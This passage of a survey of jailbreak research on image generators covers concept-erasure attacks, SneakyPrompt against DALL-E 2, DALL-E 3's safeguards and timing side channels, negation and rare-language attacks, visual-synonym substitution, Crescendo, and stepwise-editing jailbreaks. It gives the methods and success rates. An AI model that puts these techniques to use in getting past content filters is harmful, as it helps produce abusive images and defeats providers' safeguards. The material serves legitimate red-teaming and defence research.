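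Later attacks, such as TINA+, cited in *VisualErase* (2026), recover erased concepts through purely visual inputs. *VisualErase* criticises existing robust erasure methods for concentrating on prompts and embeddings associated with the concept, and argues that erasure has to change how the model forms the picture. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* cites tests in which models with erased concepts filled in missing areas of pictures or completed unfinished ones, and many still showed traces of those concepts.

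Robust erasure also makes a model worse at generating unrelated subjects. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) measured how often a classifier recognised these subjects after erasure. Accuracy fell to about 52% with GA and STEREO, two methods designed to resist attacks, and was 81.1% with the paper's own method.

The same study tested how well the erasure held. In one test, the original model began a picture of the erased subject and the edited model finished it. A classifier then recognised the subject in 9.4% of pictures from the new method, 42.7% from an older method called UCE, and between 21% and 37% from versions of ESD. In a second test, which added noise to unfinished pictures, the classifier recognised the subject in 7.0% of pictures from the new method.

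Other recent papers describe the same trade-off:

- *AEGIS* (2026) states that existing methods gain resistance to adversarial prompts at the expense of the images. It tries to avoid this by updating the erasure target during training, and reports better results on both counts.
- *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used Ring-A-Bell as its test. One rival, RECE, resisted slightly better than the paper's own method but did more damage to general concepts.
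- *GRACE* (2026) found that intervening earlier in the drawing process removes more of the target but disrupts related subjects and overall quality. Adversarial inputs still restored concepts in several of the older methods it tested.

The trade-off probably exists because concepts overlap. An input that brings back nudity also resembles harmless inputs about skin, bodies or paintings, so training the model to ignore it weakens the model's response to those too. The newest methods may have reduced this trade-off, but most of the evidence comes from the papers that propose them. Unlike Gandikota's team, their developers knew the attacks they were defending against, and attacks designed against the new methods could well do better.

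### What erasure can achieve once the weights are public

Several of these attacks need a version of the model that can still draw the erased concept. Prompting4Debugging compares the erased model with the original, and the test with unfinished pictures uses the original to start the pictures. These experiments are good evidence about whether a concept is gone, but they exaggerate the erased model's practical danger, because anyone who has the original can use it to draw the concept.

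Erasing a concept does little once a model's original weights are public. Stability AI can't recall the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that people downloaded in 2022, and researchers were still using that version for experiments in 2026. Erasure could make a difference for a new model if the developer released only the erased version, but users could still retrain it on pictures of the missing subject. The 2025 survey describes IMMA, which alters the weights in advance to make such retraining less effective.

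When a company runs the model on its server, users cannot retrain it, feed it arbitrary embeddings or switch off its output filter. Adversarially trained erasure is more useful there because it is strongest against the text prompts users can send. The company can combine it with other safeguards, although the Midjourney results show that transfer attacks can still work.

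## SneakyPrompt and DALL-E 2, 2023

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and kept the model's weights on its own servers. People used it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts and receive pictures. A filter refused prompts in 11 categories, including hate, harassment, sexual content and self-harm, but OpenAI did not publish how the filter worked.

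DALL-E 2 gave an attacker much less information than Stable Diffusion did. Rando and colleagues had read Stable Diffusion's filter in its published code, and GCG, a method of searching for attack strings against chat models, calculates gradients from a model's internals. A DALL-E 2 user could do neither. A refusal didn't show which word had caused it, how close the prompt had come to passing, or whether the filter had reacted to the text or to a finished picture. Each query also cost money, so trying thousands of variants was expensive.

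*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) presented an early automated method for getting blocked prompts past an image generator's filter. The researchers, a different team from the one behind MMA-Diffusion, were from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities. They released a first version in May 2023, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024. Their program changes a few words of a blocked prompt, sends the new version to the generator, and uses the response to choose the next change. Many of the resulting prompts make no sense to a person. Users of DALL-E 2 had noticed in 2022 that it sometimes turned nonsense into recognisable pictures.

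### The "hidden vocabulary" of 2022

When a user asked for a picture with a caption, DALL-E 2 usually drew strings of letters that weren't words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used these strings as new prompts. They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. One string from the picture produced images of vegetables and another produced images of birds, so the researchers suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that had got at their crops. A caption from a picture of two whales talking about food produced images of seafood.

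Some strings also worked in combination. When Daras and Dimakis put the word "eating" between the string for birds and one for bugs, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. But they acknowledged that the bug string produced bugs only about half the time and mostly other animals otherwise. The bird string was more reliable, though it sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a particular style. Many other strings gave random pictures, and they had to experiment a lot to find a dependable one.

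Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, disputed the claim on Twitter. IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language* reports that he could not reproduce some of the results and found that adding a style to a prompt could change its subject, although he conceded that the claim had some merit for the bird string. He attributed this to chance, or perhaps to the string's resemblance to a Latin species name, according to Huyghe's *DALL·E 2 AI program baffles scientists by inventing new language*. Daras replied that an attack doesn't have to work every time to matter, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*.

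The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* said "vocabulary" was a better description than "language", but that even this was uncertain, because few people had the access to DALL-E 2 needed to check, and those who shared its pictures had chosen them from many.

Bach (2022), an AI researcher, accepted that the bird string worked but called its connection to the captions spurious. DALL-E 2 could not spell consistently, so it drew different strings each time. In his view, these were random strings, some of which happened to correspond to something the model could draw.

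Whether or not the captions had a hidden meaning, an attacker needs only a string that looks harmless to the filter and makes the model draw the chosen subject. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) showed that people could construct such strings deliberately by combining words from different languages, and discussed what this meant for content moderation. Daras and Dimakis had already warned that nonsense prompts might get past text filters, and they considered even a few unreliable ones a security problem.

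### Why nonsense can carry meaning for a text encoder

A text encoder splits text into tokens from a fixed list, which has 49,408 entries in CLIP's case, and turns the sequence into an embedding. It splits an unfamiliar word into several shorter tokens, so every string gets an embedding, even one that nobody has ever written. The generator then produces an image of whatever that embedding resembles.

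Suppose "puppy" has the two-number embedding (3, 4) and an invented word has (3.1, 3.9). Their cosine similarity is above 0.99, so the generator would probably draw a puppy for either. A list of forbidden words would contain "puppy" but not the invented word. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that they had found a string like this, with a CLIP embedding close to that of "bird", but they could not check because they did not have access to DALL-E 2's internals.

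A filter that compares embeddings can also fail if they come from a different model than the generator's text encoder. The attacker looks for words that the two models embed differently, such as an invented word that the filter's model places among harmless words but the generator's encoder places next to "puppy".

Nobody knows exactly why a given string produces the image it does. Yinzhi Cao, the senior researcher on SneakyPrompt, suggested that the models had learned from several languages and that some invented words contain syllables resembling a real word in one of them. He also thought context mattered, according to the news article *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content*. In one of the team's examples, an irrelevant phrase replaces "dog" in a sentence about something that growls at a stranger approaching its owner. The rest of the sentence describes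 a dog, and the same phrase might not produce one elsewhere. Some of SneakyPrompt's success may therefore come from the words it leaves unchanged.

### The two conditions and the search

An altered prompt must pass the filter, and the image model must still interpret it much like the original.

Let p be the blocked prompt and p′ the altered one. The program looks for a p′ that does the following:

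maximise cos(I(M(p′)), T(p)), subject to F(p′) = 0 and a limit on the number of queries

M(p′) is the picture the generator makes from the altered prompt. I and T are CLIP's image and text encoders, so the cosine measures how well this picture matches the original description. F is 1 if the filter blocks the request and 0 if it doesn't.

The attacker can calculate the cosine on their own computer with a public version of CLIP. DALL-E 2 used a private version, but keeping the encoder secret seems to offer little protection. In tests on Stable Diffusion, every altered prompt passed the original filter whether the program used the generator's own encoder or a different one. Using the generator's own encoder only made the pictures somewhat closer to what the attacker wanted.

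SneakyPrompt chooses its replacement words by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A small neural network gives each possible replacement a probability. The program draws some replacements at random according to these probabilities, sends the prompt, and turns the response into a reward, r. If a picture comes back, the reward is its similarity to the original description. If the filter refuses, the reward is slightly negative, and more so the more queries the search has already used. The program then adjusts the network to reduce

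loss = −r × log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability that the network gave to the words it chose. When r is positive, reducing the loss makes those words more likely next time. When r is negative, it makes them less likely. A close match changes the probabilities more than a poor one, so the program learns something even from pictures that miss the target. A refusal carries less information, because it doesn't reveal by how much the prompt failed.

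Yang and colleagues also tried a version that first compares text embeddings offline and sends only promising candidates to the generator. Against Stable Diffusion's original filter, this cut the average number of queries from 9.5 to 2.2. But the pictures matched the intended subject less well, and fewer of the prompts worked a second time.

The method changed between versions of the paper. In the first, Yang and colleagues illustrated it with invented words that produced images of cats and dogs. The later version takes its replacements from CLIP's token list, which includes many ordinary English words, so the replacements are often real words that make no sense together.

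### How often it got past the filters

The researchers needed blocked prompts to start from, so they followed a Reddit post to get GPT-3.5 to write 200 prompts for "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures. They also had it write 100 prompts about cats and dogs and paired these with a filter that banned both animals, so they could demonstrate the attack without showing explicit pictures.

SneakyPrompt tested its attack on Stable Diffusion with each of six filters added in turn, and on DALL-E 2 with OpenAI's own filter. In the table, "passed at first use" is the share of altered prompts that got past the filter during the search. "Passed on reuse" is the share of those successful prompts that got past it again.

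| Filter | What it checks | Original prompts blocked | Passed at first use | Average queries | Passed on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's original | Picture, against stored text embeddings | 63% | 100% | 9.5 | 69.4% |
| List of forbidden words | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 94% | 78.8% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Image classifier | Picture | 75% | 100% | 17.2 | 71.5% |
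| Image classifier using CLIP | Picture | 82% | 100% | 22.3 | 69.7% |
| Cat and dog classifier | Picture | 81% | 99.4% | 17.3 | 59.3% |
| DALL-E 2's own | Undisclosed | 100% | 57.2% | 24.5 | 100% |

An average of 96.4% of the altered prompts got past the six filters on Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 blocked more of them, but more than half still got through, after about 25 queries on average. Yang and colleagues also tried six earlier methods on DALL-E 2, including the hand-written prompts that Rando's team had used on Stable Diffusion. Five never got past the filter, and the sixth, TextBugger, which makes small changes such as swapping letters, did so 1% of the time.

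The reviewers who accepted the paper objected that DALL-E 2 was the only closed system in the tests. The researchers replied that many other services had no well-documented API or charged too much. The 57.2% result therefore applies to one product in 2023 and doesn't show how other companies' private filters would have performed.

Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of queries SneakyPrompt needed. Against Stable Diffusion's original filter, a version that chose replacements at random also got every prompt through, but it averaged 1,094 queries instead of 9.5. Two other strategies, which chose words whose embeddings brought the prompt closest to the original, needed 189 and 405 queries and succeeded less often.

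The researchers concluded that filters with more parameters are more robust, but their evidence is weak. At 67 million parameters, the text classifier was by far the largest of the six filters, and it let through the fewest altered prompts at first use. But the image classifier using CLIP took more queries to beat than the ordinary image classifier, which had about ten times as many parameters. The filters also differed in what they checked and in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

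### Whether the pictures still showed the forbidden subject

The pass rates don't show whether the pictures were still explicit. TextBugger also scored 100% against Stable Diffusion's original filter.

Yang and colleagues measured whether the attacks' images still showed the original subject by comparing them with more than 40,000 real NSFW images. They used FID, a score that is lower when two sets of images are more alike.

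| Pictures compared with real NSFW images | FID |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, original prompts, no filter | 113 |
| Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, original filter | 132 |
| Stable Diffusion, TextBugger, original filter | 190 |
| DALL-E 2, SneakyPrompt, first use | 187 |
| DALL-E 2, SneakyPrompt, reused prompts | 243 |
| Pictures of cats and dogs | 299 |

On Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt's images were similar, as measured by FID, to those the model generated from the original prompts with no filter, while TextBugger's were much less similar. FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't measure how many of them were explicit.

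A second measurement supports the same reading. The researchers converted each filter's output on Stable Diffusion to a scale from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 blocked. SneakyPrompt lowered the text classifier's average score from 0.976 to 0.482 and the ordinary image classifier's from 0.791 to 0.411. The average similarity between the picture and the original description fell only from 0.298 to between 0.267 and 0.289, depending on the filter, so the subject had changed far less than the filters' scores.

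### What happened when a prompt was reused

Once a prompt has worked, people can share it like a DAN prompt, and the next person doesn't have to search for one. Whether it works again depends on what the filter checks. A prompt filter returns the same result for the same text every time, so every prompt that had bypassed the word list or the text classifier continued to bypass it, and would do so until someone updated the filter.

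Output filters did better against reused prompts because the generator starts from new random noise and produces a different picture each time. The share that passed fell to between 59.3% and 71.5%. Many of the successful pictures had probably only just passed the filter, since the average scores were not far below the limit of 0.5, so a small change could push the next picture over it.

The loss matters less to someone who can ask repeatedly. If each try had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 97% of the time.

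Every reused prompt also got past DALL-E 2's filter, as happened with the other prompt filters. This suggests that the check SneakyPrompt bypassed in DALL-E 2 examined the prompt's text, but OpenAI did not disclose the design, so this is a guess.

But the pictures from these reused prompts had an FID of 243, up from 187 at first use. That is closer to the score for cats and dogs than to the score for Stable Diffusion's unfiltered pictures. DALL-E 2's drawing style may account for some of its distance from Stable Diffusion, but it can't explain why the score rose when the same prompts were used on the same model again. Yang and colleagues write that the reused prompts did produce NSFW images, but the 100% figure probably overstates how reliable the prompts were.

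### Defences the researchers tried or proposed

If the attack relied on invented words, a filter could block it by rejecting any word that isn't English. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding such a check to each of the six filters on Stable Diffusion. They also adapted SneakyPrompt to the check by limiting its replacements to the 10,000 most common English words.

The extra filter, which rejects unknown words, made little difference to SneakyPrompt. With Stable Diffusion's original filter, all the altered prompts still passed at first use, the average number of queries rose from 9.5 to 12.7, and success on reuse fell from 69.4% to 65.5%. The extra filter helped the text classifier most at first use, where the share of prompts that got through fell from 78.8% to 73.6%. TextBugger, which was not adapted to the extra filter, dropped from 100% to 36.4% against the original filter. Rejecting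 unknown words therefore stops many attacks that depend on misspelling, but ordinary words in the wrong place can still work. It would also block prompts written in other languages.

Perplexity filters similarly caught GCG's strings until researchers adapted the search. A filter that considers the whole sentence may still flag an odd combination of common words. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) criticises SneakyPrompt and other word-level attacks because their unnatural text makes them easier to detect. Later automated searches have used language models to write whole prompts that read naturally.

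The researchers also proposed adversarial training, which means adding altered prompts to the filter's training data. They left this for future work. An attacker could run the search again on the new filter.

Concept erasure would not rely on a separate filter. Yang and colleagues argue that their attack also applies to erased models, because it needs only prompts and responses. However, none of the systems in their main tests had an erased concept, and an erased model may return a harmless picture instead of a refusal. The second condition would then be the hard one to meet, since there would be no filter to pass.

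### How the companies responded

The team reported the attack to OpenAI and Stability AI before publishing. OpenAI did not reply to messages sent through its online portal and by email. Stability AI discussed the findings in a video call and said it would like to develop more robust filters with the researchers.

OpenAI may have acted without replying. The photography news site PetaPixel reported in *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* (2 November 2023) that it had tried the published words in DALL-E and no longer got explicit pictures. This test doesn't show whether OpenAI had blocked those particular words or changed the system more broadly. If it had only blocked the words, anyone could have searched for new ones with the researchers' publicly released program, as with GCG's strings.

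## DALL-E 3: a language model in front of the image model

DALL-E 2, the system that SneakyPrompt attacked, worked directly from the user's words once they had passed its filter. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT users describe the picture they want to GPT-4, which then writes the prompt for the image model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). GPT-4 improves the pictures by filling in details that a vague request leaves out. It can also refuse a request or rewrite it to follow the rules.

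### From request to picture

OpenAI lists five safeguards around the image model, without giving the order in which they act:

- GPT-4 can refuse to write a prompt.
- Classifiers check the messages between the user and ChatGPT.
- Blocklists stop particular words and names.
- GPT-4 rewrites requests. It removes the names of public figures, for example, and describes branded objects in generic terms.
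- Image classifiers check the finished picture and can withhold it.

OpenAI also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. But it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent pictures that it had used for DALL-E 2, because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It added narrower filters for the worst material. DALL-E 3 therefore relied more on the safeguards outside the model.

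A chat model has an advantage over a word list because it considers the whole request. It can allow a "photo shoot" and still refuse a violent scene that contains no violent words. It can also rewrite a request instead of rejecting it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a prompt for a named head of state playing the ukulele on a beach became a prompt for "a political leader" doing the same.

OpenAI tested the safeguards on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one. The later checks were needed, since they stopped about 44% of the requests that ChatGPT had let through. OpenAI calls these prompts adversarial, but the users wrote them while using an earlier version and had no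 chance to adapt to the new safeguards.

### Persuading the chat model

A word list blocks the same words whatever reason a user gives, but the way a request is framed can get it past a chat model, because developers train the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. DAN seems to have exploited the same conflict. If an attacker presents a forbidden picture as legitimate, GPT-4 may even write the detailed prompt for it. OpenAI's testers found that DALL-E 3 often refused requests for misleading photographs or made unconvincing ones, but that asking for a particular visual style could get around the refusals and make the images more convincing.

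*Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods that ordinary users try on chatbots and on image generators. Most methods used on one type of system have a counterpart on the other.

| Strategy | Against chatbots | Against image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or art | The user presents the request as part of a story | The user presents the picture as a work of art |
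| Professional purpose | The user claims to be an expert or to need the answer for work | The user presents the picture as educational or medical material |
| Disguised wording | The user encodes or misspells the request | The user replaces revealing words with harmless ones |
| Implication | Harmless sentences together suggest a harmful request | An innocent story explains a threatening detail |
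| Gradual escalation | The user moves towards the request over several messages | The user moves towards the picture over several prompts |

The researchers' own classification lists only disguised wording and gradual escalation for image generators. The other matches in the table come from comparing their examples.

They measured success rates only for chatbots, on 15 harmful tasks. Framing a request as a novelist's research worked on all 15 with Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, on ten with GPT-4o and Qwen3, on four with Mistral, on three with Gemini and on none with Claude Sonnet 4. Hiding a harmful request among harmless ones worked better, succeeding on six tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and on at least 11 with every other model.

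Mustafa and colleagues write that developers have made significant fixes against role-play, and that most recent models refuse requests from supposed experts. The novelist pretext is closely related to both, so these fixes seem to cover familiar pretexts better than new ones. Anthropic had a similar result in 2023, when Claude v1.3 resisted persona prompts but not a combination of other techniques.

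For image generators, the researchers show selected pictures without saying how many attempts failed. These examples show that framing can work, but not how often. The researchers also report that many prompts passed the early checks and failed only after the generator had made a picture.

Persuading the chat model therefore achieves less with pictures than with text. When a chatbot accepts a false justification, its answer may already be the forbidden content. With DALL-E 3, GPT-4's answer is only a prompt. The image model still has to draw the forbidden subject, and the picture has to pass the output filter. However, some pictures, such as sexual pictures of real people, are just as harmful to the people shown when the user gives a fictional or artistic purpose.

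### Inferring the safeguards from response times

A refusal gave SneakyPrompt's search little information, but Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) found in *Exposing the Guardrails* that the time a refusal takes suggests which check caused it. Checking a word takes a fraction of a second, whereas a system that rejects a finished picture must first spend several seconds generating it.

The first tests were on DALL-E 2 and used 25 words and names that it always refused, along with slightly misspelled versions of each. It refused every correctly spelled word within 0.25 seconds and always took longer to refuse the misspelled ones. This suggests that DALL-E 2 checked prompts against a word list, then ran a second check on prompts that passed.

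For DALL-E 3, Villa and colleagues collected 42 harmful prompts from earlier studies and sent each in 27 languages and three phrasings, for a total of 3,402 requests. Most refusals came within five seconds. A small second group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most successful pictures, which points to an output filter. DALL-E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted it on another try, which they attribute to the randomness of the chat model.

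The team could take more precise measurements on ChatGPT's website, which sent GPT-4's rewritten prompt to the user's browser as GPT-4 wrote it, without displaying it. This let them time the rewriting and the drawing separately. In 362 harmless requests, a threshold of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages almost perfectly.

They then collected 40 error messages. Messages about the content policy mostly came before the 4.8-second mark. Vaguer messages about an issue with generating the image always came after it, so the researchers suspect these were really refusals by the output filter. They reported the leak to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

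From these results, they inferred the following order:

1. The chat model refuses the request or rewrites it.
2. A text filter checks the rewritten prompt.
3. A further filter compares the prompt's embedding with those of forbidden subjects.
4. An output filter checks the picture.

The timings are good evidence that some checks run before the model generates the image and at least one runs afterward. They can't show what each check does, so the team filled in those details from OpenAI's documents and earlier research.

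An attacker could use response times as a score, since a slower refusal usually means the prompt got past more checks. An automated search like SneakyPrompt's could then learn from its failures too. Villa and colleagues point out this possibility but did not build such a search.

### How rewriting changed harmful requests

Rewriting can make a harmful request milder without anyone deciding to refuse it. To measure this effect, Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They treated the 11 scores as an arrow and compared its length before and after rewriting:

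change = (|r| − |o|) / |o| × 100%

Here o is the list of scores for the original prompt and r is the list for the rewritten one. If there were only two kinds of harm, an original prompt might score (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the rewritten one (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. The change would be −90%.

Across the 33 English prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted, rewriting reduced the length by 64% on average, with a median of 84%, even though two of the three phrasings asked the chat model to leave the prompt unchanged. These figures measure only the prompt text, and a mildly worded prompt can still produce a harmful picture.

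The team also tested whether the moderation tool was one of DALL-E 3's safeguards. DALL-E 3 accepted 19 of the 363 prompts that the tool flagged (5%) and 1,731 of the 3,039 that it didn't flag (57%). It also made pictures from 11 rewritten prompts that the tool flagged. Villa and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 did not use the tool to reject prompts.

This seems to conflict with the system card, in which OpenAI gives the tool as an example of the classifiers that check ChatGPT messages. Both may be right, because the researchers ran their large test through the API, where the safeguards differed somewhat from ChatGPT's, and OpenAI may have used different thresholds or changed the system after 2023.

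A separate comparison showed that OpenAI had not carried over DALL-E 2's filters unchanged. Of 84 harmful prompts, DALL-E 2 accepted 58 and DALL-E 3 accepted 55, but their decisions differed on 19. DALL-E 3 also rewrote the prompts it accepted, so the similar totals don't mean that the two systems were equally safe.

### When the two models read a prompt differently

GPT-4 and the image model need to interpret a prompt the same way, but they often interpret negation differently. If a user asks for a bowl without bananas, a chat model interprets the request correctly, but an image model may draw bananas because the prompt mentions them.

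Villa and colleagues turned this into a jailbreak. A request that rules out a forbidden subject doesn't break GPT-4's instructions, so GPT-4 may leave the subject in the prompt, and the image model may then draw it. GPT-4's better grasp of language makes this attack possible. A list of forbidden names would catch any such request that contained the name, because a list also ignores the word "not".

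The evidence for this attack is thin. The researchers give no success rate, and the two pictures they publish concern a face mask and a magazine cover. They also found a cosine similarity of 0.956 between the embeddings of a prompt that names a politician and the same prompt with a "not" added, but two sentences that share nearly every word would probably score high anyway. They used a public version of CLIP, which may differ from DALL-E 3's own encoder. They suggest that CLIP handles negation badly because it learned from captions, which seldom describe what is missing from a picture.

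### Less-used languages

The 27 languages in the main test ranged from English, with 1.27 billion pages in the web archive Common Crawl, to languages such as Yiddish, with about 46,000. In some of the less-used languages, though not all, DALL-E 3 accepted far more of the harmful prompts than it did in English. An automatic classifier found more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures from the Yiddish prompts as from the English ones, and 1.4 times as many from the Maori ones.

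These ratios probably exaggerate the typical gap. Each language had only 126 requests, and Villa and colleagues single out Yiddish and Maori because they did especially well. With 27 languages, chance alone would put a few well above English.

Still, the result fits the idea of mismatched generalization from *Jailbroken*, since developers do most refusal training in English. The researchers extracted instructions from ChatGPT that required GPT-4 to translate requests and write its image prompts in English. The image model therefore didn't need to handle any Yiddish, as long as GPT-4 could translate the request.

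The problem has outlasted DALL-E 3. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) still lists weaker refusal training and safety classifiers in such languages as a known failing, although it relies on earlier studies. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) introduced a benchmark to expose gaps in safety models' performance in African languages.

### Proposed countermeasures

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures. Only one directly targets a jailbreak, by having the system translate every prompt into a widely used language before checking it. Another would apply the same safeguards to all of a company's image generators, so that attackers couldn't learn anything by comparing them.

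The other four would hide information. A company could send less internal data to the user's browser, and could delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation once the image model has used it, so that even a jailbroken chat model couldn't reveal it. It could also remember recently refused prompts and reject them immediately if someone sends them again, so that repeating a request would no longer give a reliable timing.

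Random delays are not enough to disguise the timings themselves, because an attacker can repeat a request and look at the shortest time. The researchers suggest picking a time at random from those of successful requests and holding back the refusal until that much time has passed. They found that standard statistical distributions fit the successful times well, but did not try the defence on a working system.

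Hiding information slows an attacker down but doesn't make the filters more accurate. It would also make ordinary users wait longer for a refusal and prevent them from seeing how the system had changed their prompt. None of the six deals directly with negation.

### Different words for the same picture

Most of these safeguards check text, but the harmful content is in the image. While testing early versions of DALL-E 3, OpenAI found that a prompt could produce an image it wanted to block by using harmless words for something that looked the same. It called such words "visual synonyms" and concluded that it needed other safeguards in addition to prompt checks.

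Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, automated the search for such words. For each unsafe word w in a prompt, a language model looks for a substitute s that meets two conditions:

similarity in appearance (w, s) ≈ 1, and similarity in meaning (w, s) ≪ 1

If a filter banned pictures of the moon, for example, a pale round cheese against a black background might look enough like the moon to replace it. Unlike with SneakyPrompt, the image model can draw exactly what the prompt describes, but the viewer sees something else. An embedding filter is unlikely to flag the prompt, because the two descriptions differ in meaning. Adding the substitutes to a blocklist would also stop people who want a picture of cheese.

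Huang and colleagues compared their method with four others on 100 unsafe prompts. One of the four, DACA, uses a language model to break a scene into separate harmless descriptions.

| Method | Passed DALL-E 2's checks | Passed DALL-E 3's checks | Time to alter one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-Guided Jailbreak | 89% | 72% | 5.5 seconds |
| DACA | 30% | 84% | 65 seconds |
| MMA-Diffusion | 59% | 59% | 30 minutes |
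| SneakyPrompt | 47% | 24% | 4.6 minutes |
| Ring-A-Bell | 19% | 14% | 7.1 minutes |

DACA did badly on DALL-E 2 mainly because its prompts were often too long for that system. The new method prepares prompts without querying the image generator, and they read like ordinary sentences.

In a larger test of 1,000 prompts, its success rate on DALL-E 3 ranged from 60.5% for pornography to 98% for illegal activities. Any prompt that got past the checks counted as a success. Nobody judged whether the pictures were harmful, and the results tables have no row for the original prompts, some of which DALL-E 3 might have accepted anyway. The substitution may also remove the harm. A picture of cheese is harmless if everyone recognises it as cheese, and discrimination or an invasion of privacy often depends more on the situation than on how an object looks.

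The researchers also asked GPT-4o to look for harmful content in the prompts. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the altered versions. It still caught more than half of the altered prompts, presumably because the rest of the sentence suggested what the user wanted.

*ART* (2024) describes tests in which safe prompts occasionally produced pictures of nudity, blood or violence, even though DALL-E 3 checks both prompts and pictures. The study gives examples but no rate. OpenAI had noticed a similar problem in an early version, which sometimes sexualised people, especially women, in response to innocent requests. A prompt filter could not reliably prevent this because the prompts were harmless.

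### Teaching a classifier to judge pictures

An output filter can catch all of these cases in principle, but developers have to train it to recognize which pictures to block. To train DALL-E 3's filter against sexual content, OpenAI first labelled pictures by running the text moderation tool on the prompts behind them. This again judged pictures by their words, and prompts that looked unsafe often produced harmless pictures. OpenAI then corrected many of the labels with a Microsoft service that judges the pictures themselves.

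The filter also missed pictures in which only a small part was offensive, much as Stable Diffusion's filter had missed nudity in detailed scenes. OpenAI therefore pasted sexual pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones and trained the filter on the results. It also pasted harmless pictures onto other harmless ones, so that the filter wouldn't just learn to recognise pasting. The improved filter also scored three sections of each new picture separately and used the highest score.

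On 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area, the original filter caught one and the final version caught 50, missing 14. False alarms on a separate test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

When this filter flagged a picture, the system could also draw the picture again, using the filter's judgement at each step to steer away from sexual content. On prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they tended to produce sexual pictures by accident, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%. This helps users who don't want a sexual picture, but it is weaker evidence that the method would stop someone who is trying to get one and can keep changing the prompt.

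OpenAI has moved towards checking text and images together in its later image generators. ChatGPT Images 2.0 already had a single checking model like the one in Images 2.5. Using a single model reduces the risk that separate checks will interpret a request differently, although the image model can still interpret the prompt differently from the checking model.

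## Harm divided between editing steps, or between picture and words

A safeguard that judges each part of a request alone can pass several parts whose combination breaks the rules. If h measures how harmful something looks and ε is the level at which the safeguard reacts, the attacker looks for parts a and b such that

h(a) < ε and h(b) < ε, but h(a and b together) > ε

The parts can be messages in a conversation, successive edits to a picture, or a picture and the words on it.

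*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) described a version for chatbots called Crescendo. The user opens with a harmless question, and each later message asks for a little more while referring back to the chatbot's own answers. In one test, the researchers estimated a 99.9% chance that Llama 2 70B would write a paragraph containing a swear word after two harmless questions about the history of swearing. Without the first question the chance was 17.3%, and when the last message mentioned the word directly instead of saying "it", the chance was below 1%. The researchers also automated the method and tried it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. It succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro, compared with 40.0% and 33.0% for PAIR. At least one of the ten attempts worked on 49 tasks with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro.

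### Editing a picture in steps

After a Crescendo conversation had produced a forbidden text, Russinovich and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to illustrate it. They got pictures that the systems would have refused to make if asked directly, but reported no success rate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, measured a related method in which the user asks for a harmless picture, then for small changes that turn it into the forbidden one.

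The changes can add something the user had left out, remove something that made the picture harmless, or swap one thing for another. A service that refuses to draw a poster calling the mayor a crook might draw one that reads "Our mayor is not a crook". The user can then ask it to delete the word "not", a request that contains nothing offensive. Sequences that removed something succeeded slightly more often (49% on average) than those that added something (44%) or swapped one thing for another (45%). The researchers suggest this is because the edit itself doesn't have to involve a sensitive word.

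To build their benchmark, Wang and colleagues had people write requests for harmful pictures in nine categories, including hate speech, violence and animal abuse. They kept 150 that all four tested services had refused. A language model then split these into 1,070 sequences of requests, most with two steps, and the researchers removed duplicates and faulty ones. Three people judged the results by majority vote, counting a sequence as successful if the service complied and the picture was harmful.

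The researchers also used 50 of the requests to compare stepwise editing with five single-message jailbreaks, such as telling the model to imagine it is a painter whose work nobody will see.

| Service | Success per editing sequence | Success per request, with stepwise editing | Success per request, with the best single-message jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 54.8% | 82% | 14% |
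| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 62.3% | 86% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 32.5% | 62% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 27.6% | 60% | 8% |

Plain requests had a 0% success rate only because the researchers had already removed any request that a service accepted, so the figure doesn't show how well the services normally refused harmful requests.
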